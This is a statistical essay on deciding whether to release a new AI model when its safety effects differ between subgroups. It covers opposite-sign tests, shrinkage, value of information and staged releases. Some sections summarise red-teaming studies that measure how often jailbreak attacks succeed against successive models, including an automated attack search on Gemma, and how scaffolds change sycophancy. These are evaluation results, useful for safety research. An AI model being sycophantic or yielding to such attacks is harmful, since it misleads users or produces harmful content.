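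The two kinds of test therefore give developers opposite incentives. If a regulator accepts a release unless a Gail–Simon test finds opposite signs, a developer does best to test as little as possible. Requiring proof that no subgroup is worse by more than the margin gives the developer a reason to test more, but it may delay approval of a good model for a long time. The margin test seems right for a few subgroups where harm would be serious, but unworkable for 224 subgroups.

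Margins can also help with an ambiguous result. Bayman and colleagues re-examined a trial of cooling patients during surgery for ruptured brain aneurysms. Among men, 69% of cooled patients had a good outcome, compared with 57% of the others. Among women, the figures were 64% and 66%. The conventional interaction test gave a p-value of 0.03, but the Gail–Simon p-value was above 0.20. Their Bayesian method started with a 16% probability of opposite signs, which the data raised to 64%. They then set 10 percentage points as the smallest effect that would matter to patients. The probability that cooling helped one sex and harmed the other, each by at least that much, was practically zero. So cooling may well have harmed women slightly, but it almost certainly did not harm them seriously.

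### Shrinking estimates or acting on each one

A developer that can make a split release has to choose a model for subgroup 2 even if the evidence is weak. In the small test, the estimate for that subgroup is +30, with a standard error of 27. Statisticians disagree about how much the developer should rely on such an estimate.

Many would shrink it, which means moving it towards the average for all subgroups. Bayman and colleagues treat the effects in different subgroups as draws from a single normal distribution. If the developer knows the mean and standard deviation of that distribution, then

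shrunk effect = mean + weight × (estimate − mean)

weight = standard deviation² ÷ (standard deviation² + standard error²)

A precise estimate gets a weight near 1 and hardly moves, but a noisy one moves most of the way to the mean. Suppose earlier releases suggest a mean of −10 and a standard deviation of 15. The weight for subgroup 2 is then 225 ÷ (225 + 744), or about 0.23, and the estimate shrinks from +30 to about −1, so the developer would give subgroup 2 the new model. With the large test, the weight is about 0.75 and the estimate shrinks only to +20, so the developer would keep the old model for that subgroup.

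The conclusion from the small test depends on the standard deviation. If it were 20 rather than 15, the shrunk estimate would be +4, which favours the old model. A developer with only a few past releases can hardly tell 15 from 20. Shrinkage also assumes that nothing distinguishes one subgroup from the others in advance. Dixon and Simon proposed a similar method in 1991 and, according to Bayman and colleagues, advised against applying it to any subgroup of special interest from the start.

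Work on minimax regret, Savage's criterion of the smallest maximum regret, instead favors choosing a treatment separately for each subgroup. In 2004 Manski calculated how large a sample must be to guarantee that a planner does better this way. In 2009 the economist Jörg Stoye proved the stronger result that, however small the sample, the minimax-regret rule chooses each subgroup's treatment using only that subgroup's data, unless the planner assumes some link between the effects in different subgroups. Without such a link, results from one subgroup carry no information about another, and pooling them could hide a large harm.

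In the small test, following the sign of subgroup 2's own noisy estimate risks little and can avoid a much larger regret. If the true effect in subgroup 2 is +30, a developer that follows the estimate's sign makes the wrong choice about 14% of the time, for a regret of 0.8 harmful answers per 10,000 requests overall. A developer that ignores the estimate and gives subgroup 2 the new model because that model is better on average has a regret of 6. If the true effect is −10, following the estimate has a regret of about 0.7, and ignoring it has none. The developer can reasonably act on the estimate even though the Gail–Simon test has not found opposite signs, because choosing a model for subgroup 2 requires less proof than announcing that the new model harms it.

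Stoye also pointed out that as the subgroups become more numerous, each has fewer observations, until the rule ignores the data altogether. A planner who considered each star sign separately would also withhold aspirin from patients born under Gemini and Libra. That would be a mistake. There is no reason to think that star signs affect how aspirin works, so the 12 effects are almost certainly nearly the same.

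The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much the developer already knows. If the subgroups are as arbitrary as days of the week, the developer should shrink their estimated effects strongly toward the overall average. If a new model has been retrained to handle images, it is quite plausible that the effect on requests with images differs from the effect on other requests, and the developer should give much more weight to the results from the image requests themselves.

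### One scaffold with opposite effects on two models

Published comparisons of AI models contain plenty of effects with opposite signs, but their authors have mostly observed them without testing for them.

The largest study of this kind, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), tests scaffolds, the software that developers put around a model to divide up its work, give it tools or check its answers. The study asked six models from different companies largely the same questions in four configurations. One was a direct call to the model. The ReAct scaffold let the model reason in steps and use simple tools. The multi-agent scaffold had a second copy of the model criticise the first one's answer. The map-reduce scaffold had the model break each question into sub-questions, answer them separately and combine the answers. The questions came from four benchmarks, covering social bias, truthfulness,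 sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and whether a model refuses the right requests. After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained.

In this study the new option is a scaffold, the old option is the direct call, and the subgroups are the models. These results for map-reduce on sycophancy are the percentages of answers that were sycophantic or unreadable.

| | Direct call | Map-reduce | Effect |
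|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.0 | 67.8 | +16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 65.4 | 69.6 | +4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 67.8 | 66.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.5 | 54.2 | −3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89.0 | 70.2 | −18.8 |
| All five | 66.2 | 65.8 | −0.4 |

Average sycophancy hardly changes, but Opus gets much worse and Llama 4 gets much better. Gringras tested whether the scaffolds' effects on sycophancy differed between models and found very strong evidence that they did, but did not test for opposite signs. The published rates, with about 500 questions per model and configuration, allow a rough Gail–Simon test for opposite signs. The statistic is about 32, far above the critical value of 6.50 for five subgroups.

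That result depends on Opus. Without it, DeepSeek is the only model that got worse, and the statistic falls to about 2, below the 5.43 needed for four subgroups. This matters because Gringras built most of the testing software with Opus 4.6 and warns that this could have given Opus an advantage, perhaps especially in the direct calls. An inflated score in those calls would exaggerate the later fall. A bias of nearly 17 points seems unlikely when a program scored the answers against a fixed key, but Gringras rightly asks for an independent team to repeat the work with software built on another model.

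The benchmark's questions describe a user with certain views, and the difference may arise because the models sometimes carried those views into their sub-questions. Opus did this in about half of its answers and Llama 4 in about a quarter. Opus resisted sycophancy 19% of the time when it carried the views over and 46% when it did not. This is a correlation that Gringras looked for only after seeing the results, so it may not explain the difference.

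The October 2026 version of the study replaces figures that Gringras gave in a February post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*. The post included Gemini 3 Pro in the sycophancy results and reported that every scaffold improved the average by more than 2 points. Gringras later dropped the Gemini 3 Pro records because an older Gemini model had supplied the answers, and the average improvement under map-reduce shrank to 0.4 points. The average depended on which models were included, but the changes for Opus and Llama 4 are the same in both versions.

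### Averages that are close to zero

Across all four benchmarks, the ReAct and multi-agent scaffolds each raised the average risk by 0.8 percentage points. Gringras had decided in advance to treat any change of less than 2 points in either direction as negligible. Both scaffolds passed the two one-sided tests needed to show that their effects were this small, one ruling out a rise of 2 points or more and the other a fall of 2 points or more. Their effects were also statistically significant, which is consistent with this result because a large sample can show both that an effect is real and that it is tiny.

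This near-equivalence applies only to the average. Under the multi-agent scaffold, the risk rose by 3.9 points for both GPT-5.2 and Mistral and fell by 3.8 for Llama 4. The Gail–Simon statistic across the six models, calculated from the published rates, is roughly 9, above the critical value of 7.48. This is fair evidence that the effects differ in sign, even though the average passed a strict test of equivalence. A developer would have to run the margin test on each model to claim that the scaffold is harmless for each one, and GPT-5.2 and Mistral would fail it.

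Effects of opposite sign also appeared within the bias benchmark. Some of its questions cannot be answered from the passage provided, and the correct response is to say so. The multi-agent scaffold raised accuracy on these from 96.8% to 98.6%, a statistically significant gain. On questions that can be answered from the passage, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. A critic looking for bias may push a model towards saying that it cannot tell, even when the passage gives the answer. Gringras found a similar pattern in a separate experiment with instructions to review answers strictly for bias.

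Map-reduce had a larger average effect, raising the risk by 7.3 points. It raised the risk by 19.3 points on the truthfulness benchmark and lowered it by 8.4 points on the refusal benchmark. If a developer's traffic resembled only these two benchmarks, map-reduce would lower the average risk once refusal questions exceeded about 70% of the traffic.

Gringras also estimated how reliable a single combined safety score would be. The measure runs from 0, if differences between models' combined scores are all noise or quirks of the chosen benchmarks, to 1, if they would hold up across similar benchmarks. The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Gringras concludes that a combined score should not decide whether to release a model. That seems a sensible precaution, but with only six models and four benchmarks, the interval is too wide to show that combined scores are unreliable.

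Even a perfectly reliable score of this kind would not predict harm in use, because Gringras weights each benchmark by its number of questions rather than its share of real requests. Truthfulness, for example, counts for 31% of the total because its benchmark has 817 questions.

### Effects that depend on the answer format

A sign can also flip because of question format. In a smaller experiment, Gringras gave five models 220 questions, each with and without a list of possible answers. Without the list, the share of safe answers rose from 33.7% to 53.3% on sycophancy, from 94.3% to 99.2% on bias and from 79.3% to 85.0% on truthfulness, while the share of correct answers on a general knowledge test fell from 85.4% to 76.2%. The gap for bias is now 4.8 points, down from 16.2 in the February post.

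A program scored the multiple-choice answers, while another AI model judged the open-ended ones, so some of these gaps may come from the scoring rather than the models' behavior. A developer that replaced GPT-5.2 with Opus 4.6 would see sycophantic answers rise by 15 points on the multiple-choice questions and fall by 15 on the open-ended ones. That reversal is based on 70 questions, and Gringras only observed it. Users seldom give a chatbot a list of answers to choose from, so the open-ended result is probably the better guide, provided the AI judge is reliable.

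Answer format also accounts for part of map-reduce's average harm. When the models broke a question into sub-questions, they usually left out the list of possible answers. Gringras tested a version that restored the list on bias and truthfulness questions, and it recovered between 40% and 91% of the lost safety for four models but none for Llama 4. A developer that measured only the 7.3-point average harm might conclude that the scaffold makes models less safe, when in many cases the models had not seen the answer options.

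### Successive releases of one model family

The remaining evidence is closer to the fictitious release, because it compares older models with their successors. For *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, 26 specialists wrote 726 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, half of them text only and half with images. Human raters judged the answers of four models and, later, of their four successors. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the success rate fell from 30% to 26% for text attacks but rose from 9% to 27% for attacks with images.

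With effects of −4 for text attacks and +18 for image attacks, the average effect is zero when images make up 4 ÷ (4 + 18), or about 18%, of the attacks. GPT-5 did worse on average in this study because half of the attacks used images. Alibaba's Qwen models showed the reverse pattern: the rate for image attacks fell from 47% to 35%, while the rate for text attacks rose from 31% to 33%.

The researchers showed that the gap between text and images differed between models, but they did not test for opposite signs. The rise for image attacks on GPT is far too large to be chance. The fall for text attacks is much less certain. With 363 prompts of each kind, each counted once, the Gail–Simon statistic is about 1.4, below the critical value of 2.71. The rater panel also changed between the two rounds. If the later raters were slightly more lenient, the true change for text could be zero or positive.

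The figure for text attacks on GPT-4o is also uncertain, because the paper's table of results gives 30% but its main text gives 4.3%. If 4.3% were correct, text attacks would have become much more successful and both effects would have the same sign. The table is more likely to be right, since it matches the change that the paper reports elsewhere and the direction of the effect in its statistical model. Still, it would be unwise to cite this as an established case of opposite signs.

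*Lingua-SafetyBench* has much more data. It divides harmful requests by whether the danger lies mainly in the text or the image, and by whether the language is one of two with more training data (English and Chinese) or one of eight with less. From Qwen2-VL to Qwen2.5-VL, the rate of harmful answers fell in three of the four combinations, by 6 to 18 percentage points, but rose from 35.9% to 37.4% for requests in the eight other languages where the danger lay mainly in the image.

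The researchers did not test for opposite signs here either, but their confidence intervals for that rise do not overlap. The intervals imply a Gail–Simon statistic of about 41, against a critical value of 5.43. That figure is too high, because the benchmark repeats each item in eight languages and the researchers tested two sizes of each model. If all 16 answers to an item always agreed, the statistic would be only about 2.6. The correct value must lie between the two, so the small rise is probably real but not certain.

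The reason for the rise is also unclear. The researchers suggest that models can seem safe in these languages because they misread the image and give an irrelevant answer. A newer model that understood the image better would then give more harmful answers, and put its users at higher risk, even if its safeguards were no weaker.

The most striking reversal is in Google's Gemma models, but it also has the weakest evidence. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) used an automated search that repeatedly altered attacks and kept the ones that worked best against each model. An AI judge decided whether each answer was harmful. The figures below are the percentages of attacks in the final collections that succeeded, averaged over three runs.

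| | Gemma 2 | Gemma 4 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 47.2 | 1.9 | −45.3 |
| Illegal activity | 21.3 | 0.0 | −21.3 |
| Copyright | 34.3 | 25.0 | −9.3 |
| Chemical and biological | 7.4 | 0.0 | −7.4 |
| Other harmful content | 4.2 | 0.0 | −4.2 |
| Harassment | 0.0 | 1.9 | +1.9 |
| Misinformation | 16.7 | 52.8 | +36.1 |
| All categories | 19.0 | 12.3 | −6.7 |

Gemma 4 is safer overall and much safer on cybercrime, but less safe on misinformation. Mitra makes no claim of statistical significance. With three runs per model, the test Mitra uses could not give a p-value below 0.10, even if every run on one model gave a higher figure than every run on the other. Results also varied between runs of the same model. On copyright, attacks on Gemma 4 succeeded 2.8% of the time in two runs and 69.4% in the third. The opposite signs are therefore only an observation, though the 36-point difference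 on misinformation deserves a larger test.

The search developed separate attacks against each model, so the table does not compare answers to the same prompts. Mitra also gave every model 400 unaltered prompts, and the success rate was 5.2% for Gemma 2 and 4.6% for Gemma 4, which is practically no change. The table is more relevant to attackers who adapt to whichever model they face. A developer concerned about attackers who want misinformation should compare the models on that category alone, after checking the judge. When Mitra had a larger model review nine answers that the judge had labelled as harmful misinformation, the larger model gave only six the same label.

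## What further evidence is worth

A developer that suspects a new model harms one subgroup can usually run another test, but the test is worthwhile only if its result might change the developer's decision. The value of information is how much seeing a piece of evidence before deciding is expected to improve the decision, without subtracting the cost of getting the evidence.

So far, the fictitious release has had an effect of +30 in subgroup 2. Suppose instead that the developer sees a 20% chance that the new model has a flaw that affects only subgroup 2. The effect in subgroup 2 is +150 with the flaw and 0 without it, so the expected effect is still +30. The effect in subgroup 1 is −20, and everyone must get the same model.

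| | Probability | Average effect of release | Better choice | Effect of better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 80% | −16 | Release | −16 |
| Flaw | 20% | +14 | Keep old model | 0 |
| Expected | | −10 | | −12.8 |

Releasing now has an expected effect of −10 harmful answers per 10,000 requests, as before. With a perfect test for the flaw, the developer would release the model only if it had no flaw, and the expected effect would be −12.8. The test would therefore prevent an expected 2.8 more harmful answers per 10,000 requests. This is the 20% chance of finding the flaw multiplied by the 14 harmful answers the flawed model would add.

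Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a test raises an alarm with probability t if the flaw exists and probability f if it doesn't. If the developer withholds the model after an alarm, then

value of the test = 2.8t − 12.8f

The test is worth 1.24 if the chance of an alarm is 90% with the flaw (t) and 10% without it (f). If t is 60% and f is 30%, the formula gives −2.16, so the developer should release the model even after an alarm, and the test is worth nothing. An alarm should change the decision only if it is at least 4.6 times as likely with the flaw as without it.

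A test with 2,000 prompts from subgroup 2 for each model would be enough here. Without the flaw, each model would give about 12 harmful answers. With it, the new model would give about 42. If the developer withholds the new model whenever it gives at least 17 more harmful answers than the old one, the test is worth about 2.7, so a larger test could add only about 0.1. The same number of prompts was far too few to establish an effect of +30, but here the developer only needs to know whether the effect is above +80, where the average effect becomes positive.

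A larger test is worth more if the developer knows only the results of the small test described earlier, with 8,000 prompts from subgroup 1 and 2,000 from subgroup 2. The estimated average effect was −10, with a standard error of about 9.7. If the developer has no other information and its uncertainty is roughly normal, then

value of perfect information = standard error × [φ(z) − z × Φ(−z)]

Here z is the size of the estimate divided by its standard error, φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a given point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. The result is about 0.76 harmful answers per 10,000 requests. A further test ten times as large as the small one would be worth about 0.65 per 10,000, or 6,500 harmful answers over 100 million requests. That seems ample reason to run the 200,000 prompts, if the developer can grade the answers cheaply and the delay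 is short (see "Deciding now, waiting, or releasing in stages").

### Why free evidence cannot hurt on average

The test with a 90% chance of catching the flaw and a 10% chance of a false alarm illustrates the general proof. Each entry below is one test result's contribution to the expected effect.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | +1.24 | −11.24 | −10 |
| Keep old model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
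| Better option for each result | 0 | −11.24 | −11.24 |

A developer that decides now has to choose a whole row, and the best total is −10. A developer that waits for the test can choose the lower entry in each column, for a total of −11.24. In general, an entry is

sum over all possible states of (probability of the state × probability of the result in that state × effect of the option in that state)

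and, for any number of options and results,

sum over results of (lowest entry for that result) ≤ lowest, over options, of (sum of that option's entries)

The inequality holds because the lowest entry in a column can't be higher than the entry for the option the developer would have chosen without the test. A developer can always ignore free evidence, so the best way to use it is at least as good as deciding without it.

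The statistician I. J. Good published this proof in 1967, and Skyrms sets it out in *The Value of Knowledge*. Good cited earlier work that partly anticipated it, including a 1961 book by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer. Skyrms adds that Savage had proved a version in 1954 and that the philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched one in the 1920s. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another early version in a neglected 1931 paper.

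The statistician David Blackwell proved a related theorem about comparing two tests. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) explains that one test is more informative than another if someone could reproduce the second test's results by adding noise to the first's, without knowing the truth. If there are finitely many possible states and losses are bounded, the first test is at least as good for every decision exactly when this condition holds. A test with 20,000 prompts is more informative than one with 2,000 of the same kind, because the developer could reproduce the smaller test by discarding 18,000 results at random.

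These theorems are about expectations, so a particular test can still mislead. In the example, the developer has an 8% chance of withholding a model that has no flaw. Good's proof also assumes that the decision maker will update its beliefs correctly and then choose the best option, and that gathering the evidence doesn't change the situation. Skyrms illustrates the last assumption with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, knows it is dry because he has already lit it. A developer would have a similar problem if its testers' attacks leaked and users began to copy them.

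Philosophers disagree about how general Good's theorem is. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls its conclusion "clearly false" and examines the assumptions behind its proof. According to Wheeler, the usual Bayesian reply is that apparent exceptions all involve a hidden downside to learning. Skyrms shows that the theorem fails for evidential decision theory. In his example, a psychologist has put $1 million in a closed box only if her test predicted that a person would take that box alone and leave a visible $1,000 behind. Someone who follows evidential decision theory would refuse to look inside first, even at no charge, because after looking they would take both the box and the $1,000 whatever they saw, and taking both is a sign that the box is empty. This exception matters little for ordinary safety tests, where nobody has predicted the developer's choice.

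### Evidence that cannot change the choice

Good's inequality becomes an equality if one option is best for every possible result. Savage's sure-thing principle covers the same situation. The businessman in his example would buy the property whichever candidate won, so news of the winner was worth nothing to him.

A developer can therefore be very unsure about the effect in a subgroup and still gain nothing from testing it. If the effect in subgroup 2, which makes up a fifth of requests, were certain to lie between 0 and +60, the risk there could change by anything from no increase to a doubling. The average effect would still lie between −16 and −4, so the developer would release the model whatever the test result.

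Richard Jeffrey's version of the story, in which buying the property helps a disastrous candidate for mayor, is an exception. With the figures given earlier, waiting until after the election to buy has an expected value of −0.4 × $20 million + $1 million = −$7 million, which is better than buying before the election (−$9 million) or never buying (−$8 million). But the businessman doesn't need to know the result, since he buys whoever wins. He gains by waiting because his purchase can no longer influence the election.

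### Whom a model harms and how much

"We don't know whom the new model will harm" can mean that the developer can't tell which requests belong to subgroup 2, or that it doesn't know how the model affects that subgroup. Evidence about one of these questions may be useless in cases where evidence about the other would help.

Learning which subgroup a request belongs to helps only if the developer can treat the subgroups differently. In the original release, with known effects of −20 and +30, a perfect classifier would prevent 6 harmful answers per 10,000 requests if the developer can make a split release. If everyone must get the same model, the classifier would prevent none, because the developer already knows the mix and would release the model anyway. Rothery, Alarid Escudero and colleagues (2025), in *PD144 Uncertainty In Precision Medicine*, make a similar point about medicine, where doctors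 can tailor treatment only to characteristics they can identify, and may need a diagnostic test to identify them.

Learning the size of a subgroup effect can change a decision made for everyone. In the example of the flaw, the developer only needs enough labelled prompts to measure the effect in subgroup 2 before release. It doesn't need to know which requests are in that subgroup once the model is in use.

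With a split release, the developer can give subgroup 1 the new model and leave subgroup 2 with the old one, for an effect of −16 whether or not the flaw exists. Testing for the flaw is then worth nothing, because even a flawless new model would not improve subgroup 2. This holds only if the new model has no chance of helping subgroup 2. The table gives the value of a perfect test under three sets of beliefs about the effect in subgroup 2, all with a mean of +30.

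| Possible effects in subgroup 2 | Same model for everyone | Split release possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (80%) or +150 (20%) | 2.8 | 0 |
| −10 (80%) or +190 (20%) | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| −10 (50%) or +70 (50%) | 0 | 1.0 |

In the last row, the average effect is either −18 or −2, so a developer that has to treat everyone alike would release the model in both cases and has no use for the test. If it can split the release, the test has a 50% chance of showing that subgroup 2 should get the new model too, which would prevent another 2 harmful answers per 10,000 requests. Being able to treat subgroups differently can therefore make further testing either more or less valuable.

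### The value of heterogeneity in medicine

Health economists have measured these quantities with real data. *The Value of Heterogeneity for Cost-Effectiveness Subgroup Analysis* (Espinoza, Manca and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes the static value of heterogeneity, which is the gain from using existing evidence to treat subgroups differently, from the dynamic value, which is the further gain that new evidence about the subgroups could bring.

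Their case study uses a trial that compared an invasive strategy with a conservative one in 1,810 patients with a type of acute coronary syndrome (a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart). They measured results in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to a year in full health, and subtracted one QALY for every £20,000 of cost. On average the invasive strategy cost about £21,960 for each QALY it gained, more than the £20,000 rate, so a health service that had to treat everyone alike would choose the conservative one. The figures below are in net QALYs for an estimated 556,723 future patients.

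| Patients divided by | Gain from treating subgroups differently | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10,755 |
| Diabetes (2 subgroups) | 5,811 | 8,978 |
| Diabetes and a heart conduction fault (4) | 7,178 | 8,275 |
| Diabetes, earlier heart attack and smoking (8) | 8,131 | 9,068 |
| Those three and the conduction fault (16) | 9,400 | 8,505 |
| All six characteristics (49) | 10,971 | 8,447 |

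Dividing patients into 49 subgroups gained slightly more than removing all uncertainty would have if everyone still got the same treatment. Dividing them by diabetes alone provided over half of that gain, and each further division added less per subgroup it created. The value of perfect information mostly fell as the divisions became finer, but it rose between four and eight subgroups, which fits the mixed pattern in the model release.

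The estimated gain for 49 subgroups is probably somewhat too high. Espinoza and colleagues chose the six characteristics partly because the same trial suggested they mattered, and the subgroups contain only 37 patients on average. The estimate also leaves out the costs of tailoring treatment, such as writing more complicated guidelines and checking that doctors follow them. These costs may be small here, since doctors already record all six characteristics, but in general they make the best number of subgroups lower than the number with the largest gross gain.

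Patients can also differ in what they want. Basu and Meltzer (2007), in *Value of Information on Preference Heterogeneity and Individualized Care*, studied treatment choices for 65-year-old American men with prostate cancer. They estimated that finding the most cost-effective treatment for each man, given his preferences, would be worth about $70 million a year, while finding the most cost-effective treatment on average would be worth only $0.7 million. But almost all the value of individual choice disappears if the people choosing treatments ignore the treatments' relative costs, as can happen with insurance.

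### When more of the same data cannot help

Good's theorem guarantees that free evidence is worth at least zero. This is little help to a developer with a limited budget, because some evidence is worth nothing however much of it the developer collects.

If a developer knows only the mix of subgroups and the averages of 52 and 42, the risk in subgroup 2 could be anywhere from 0 to 260 under the old model and from 0 to 210 under the new one. The effect on that subgroup could therefore be anywhere from −260 to +210, and millions more answers without subgroup labels would not narrow that range.

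Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition*, propose a way to recognise this problem before spending money on more data. They deal with records in which some unmeasured factor influences both the choice of option and the outcome, but their reasoning also works for missing labels:

1. Find all the true averages that are plausible given the sample.
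2. For each of them, work out the range of effects that would be consistent with it.
3. Find the effects that lie in every one of these ranges.

More data of the same kind is unlikely to rule out the effects found in the last step. If those effects include both positive and negative values, the developer needs a different kind of evidence to determine the sign.

Suppose the developer knows each average only to within 5. The effect in subgroup 2 could then be anywhere from −285 to +235, and every value from −235 to +185 remains possible whatever the true averages are. More records could therefore at most rule out values outside that narrower range. Labelling a few thousand requests by subgroup would reduce the uncertainty much more. For unmeasured factors, Rahman and colleagues recommend measuring some of them or running a randomised trial. Their method assumes that the analyst knows which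 variables influence which, so a developer can't use it to detect errors in that assumption.

### When better data leads to worse decisions

The theorems of Good and Blackwell assume that whoever acts on the evidence chooses the best option each time. Many organisations instead follow rules fixed in advance. Suppose a developer's policy is to withhold any model for which a Gail–Simon test finds significant evidence of opposite signs. In the original release, with effects of −20 and +30, releasing the model would reduce total harm. With 10,000 prompts per model, the test finds opposite signs about 19% of the time, so the expected effect of the policy is 0.81 × −10 = −8.1. With 100,000 prompts, it finds them about 97% of the time and the expected effect is only −0.3, so the more accurate test leaves the developer with more harmful answers.

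Iqbal and Rainforth prove exactly when better data can increase expected harm under a rule that depends only on the decision maker's beliefs. The rule's expected harm can be plotted as a curve against the probability that the model has a flaw. Better data never increases expected harm if and only if this curve is concave, meaning that a straight line between two points on it never passes above it. Always choosing the best option gives a concave curve.

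Further evidence can make the expected result worse if the decision rule doesn't always choose the best option. Suppose the developer withholds any model with more than a 25% probability of the flaw. At the initial 20%, it releases the model, for an expected effect of −10. If it first runs the weak test, it has a 60% chance of catching the flaw and a 30% chance of a false alarm. After an alarm, the probability of a flaw rises to 33% and the developer withholds the model. Without an alarm, which happens 64% of the time, the probability falls to 12.5% and the developer releases the model, for an expected effect of −12.25. The overall expected effect is therefore −7.84, which is worse than −10. A developer that chose the best option would release the model whatever the weak test showed, and get −10.

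In one of Iqbal and Rainforth's simulations, a drug company tests a therapy that may help all patients or only those with a certain biomarker, and a regulator applies a fixed statistical test. If the company plans as though the regulator shares its beliefs and goals, it runs no trial and gains nothing under the regulator's actual test. The best trial with fixed sample sizes is worth about €52 million to the company, and one that can drop a group of patients halfway is worth about €58 million.

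Fixed rules can still protect the public, because a company that has spent a year on a new model has a strong incentive to explain away a bad result. But the rule should follow from what the decision is meant to achieve. *Addressing Subgroup Specific Treatment Effects to Avoid Inefficient Care*, a simulation study of decisions about which treatments to fund, found that ignoring known differences between subgroups leads to worse decisions, and so does letting statistical tests determine whether to use them.

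### Paying for news that would not change the choice

People often pay for evidence that they would not use. Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, named this pattern after the uncertainty between two outcomes that causes it. In their best-known experiment, students imagined that they had just taken a tough exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii. The offer would expire the next day, but for a non-refundable $5 they could keep it open for one more day. Some were told that they had passed and others that they had failed, while a third group would learn the result only after the offer expired. Shafir (1993), in a paper with Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky, gives the results:

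| | Buy | Don't buy | Pay $5 to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 54% | 16% | 30% |
| Failed | 57% | 12% | 31% |
| Result unknown | 32% | 7% | 61% |

Most students who knew their result bought the holiday, whether they had passed or failed, but most of those who didn't know it paid to find out first. Tversky and Shafir's explanation is that students who have passed can see the holiday as a reward and those who have failed can see it as a consolation, while those who don't know lack a clear reason to go.

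The students may have had a good reason to pay for the result, if some would go only if they passed and others only if they failed. The researchers asked another 123 people what they would do in each case, and two-thirds gave the same answer for both. The result mattered to only about a third, well short of the 61% who paid. But about 30% paid to wait even when they already knew the result, so some of the 61% probably just wanted another day to think.

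Tversky and Shafir also offered students a second round of a gamble with equal chances of winning $200 and losing $100. When told they had won the first round, 69% accepted, and when told they had lost, 59% did. When the same students didn't know the outcome, only 36% accepted. This violates the sure-thing principle more directly, because the students had no option to wait for the outcome before deciding.

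Ziano, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Replication*, repeated both experiments with 890 people online. They measured the effects with Cramér's V, which is 0 if knowing the outcome makes no difference to people's choices and 1 if it determines them completely. The effect was 0.30 for the Hawaii problem, compared with 0.22 in the original. For the gamble it was 0.11, compared with 0.26, and the confidence interval included zero. The evidence that people pay for useless news is therefore good, but the evidence that they turn down a good gamble because they don't know how the last one ended is much weaker.

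Waiting for information can also change how people use it. In *On the Pursuit and Misuse of Useless Information*, Bastardi and Shafir (1998) asked students to act as loan officers and consider an applicant with an unpaid debt. Of the students told that the debt was $5,000, 29% approved the loan. A second group was told that it was either $5,000 or $25,000 and that they could wait a day to find out which. Three-quarters waited, and then learned that it was $5,000. In the second group as a whole, 56% eventually approved the loan, although those who waited ended up with the same information as the first group. Waiting seems to have led students to treat the lower debt as good news and a reason to approve.

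The effect also works in the other direction. When students knew that a less popular professor would teach a course, 18% declined to take it. When they could wait to find out who would teach it, and those who waited learned it would be the less popular professor, 29% of the group declined.

The participants were students making hypothetical choices, and a company with a formal release process may do better. But a developer could postpone a release to learn what share of requests will be hard, then withhold the model because the share is higher than it hoped, even though the model is safer for both easy and hard requests. To avoid this, it can write down before a test what it will do after each possible result. If it would do the same thing every time, it doesn't need the test for this decision, though the result may still help with other decisions, such as staffing.

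## Deciding now, waiting, or releasing in stages

A developer that waits for a test leaves its users with the old model in the meantime. Take the release with the possible flaw again, with an average effect of −16 if there is no flaw (80% likely) and +14 if there is one. A perfect test would show which is true, but it takes a fraction d of the period in which the new model would be in use. Everyone must get the same model. The developer has three options, with these effects per 10,000 requests over the whole period:

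- Release permanently: −10.
- Wait for the test, then release only if there is no flaw: −12.8 × (1 − d).
- Release now, test meanwhile, and withdraw the model if it has the flaw: −10 × d − 12.8 × (1 − d) = −12.8 + 2.8d.

Waiting beats permanent release only if d is below about 0.22, which means a test of about 80 days for a model that would be in use for a year. But if withdrawing the model causes no loss, releasing it and testing at the same time is better than either. It beats waiting by 10d because people use a model that is probably safer during the test.

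Withdrawing the new model usually imposes a burden, because businesses may have rebuilt their products around it and the developer has to keep the old one ready. Let K be this burden, expressed as an equivalent number of harmful answers per 10,000 requests over the whole period. The developer bears it only if it finds the flaw, so the expected burden is 0.2K. Waiting is therefore better than releasing and testing when 0.2K > 10d, that is, when K > 50d. Once the developer has found the flaw, withdrawing the model prevents 14 × (1 − d) harmful answers, so it is worth doing only if K is smaller than that.

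| Time the test takes | Release permanently | Wait | Release and test, free withdrawal | Release and test, K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −10 | −11.52 | −12.52 | −10.92 |
| 20% | −10 | −10.24 | −12.24 | −10.64 |
| 30% | −10 | −8.96 | −11.96 | −10.36 |

If K is 8, the developer should wait for the fastest of these tests but release while running either of the other two. The two limits on K meet where d is about 0.22, and waiting is never the best option for a test slower than that. In that case, the developer should release right away and should run the test only if the burden of withdrawal is small enough to make withdrawal worthwhile.

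### Choosing the first stage

Developers often begin with a small share of users. Suppose the new model goes to a random share g of requests during the test, and that the cost of withdrawal is proportional to g. The effect over the whole period is then

−12.8 × (1 − d) + g × (0.2K − 10d)

This is linear in g, so the best share is either 0 or 100%. A partial release makes sense only if some effect does not grow in proportion to g. For example, if withdrawing a model from twice as many users carries four times the penalty, the penalty is K × g². With K at 8 and a test that takes 10% of the period, the best first stage covers about 31% of requests. Its effect is −11.7, compared with −11.5 for waiting and −10.9 for releasing to everyone. Harms that grow faster than the number of failures are another reason to start small.

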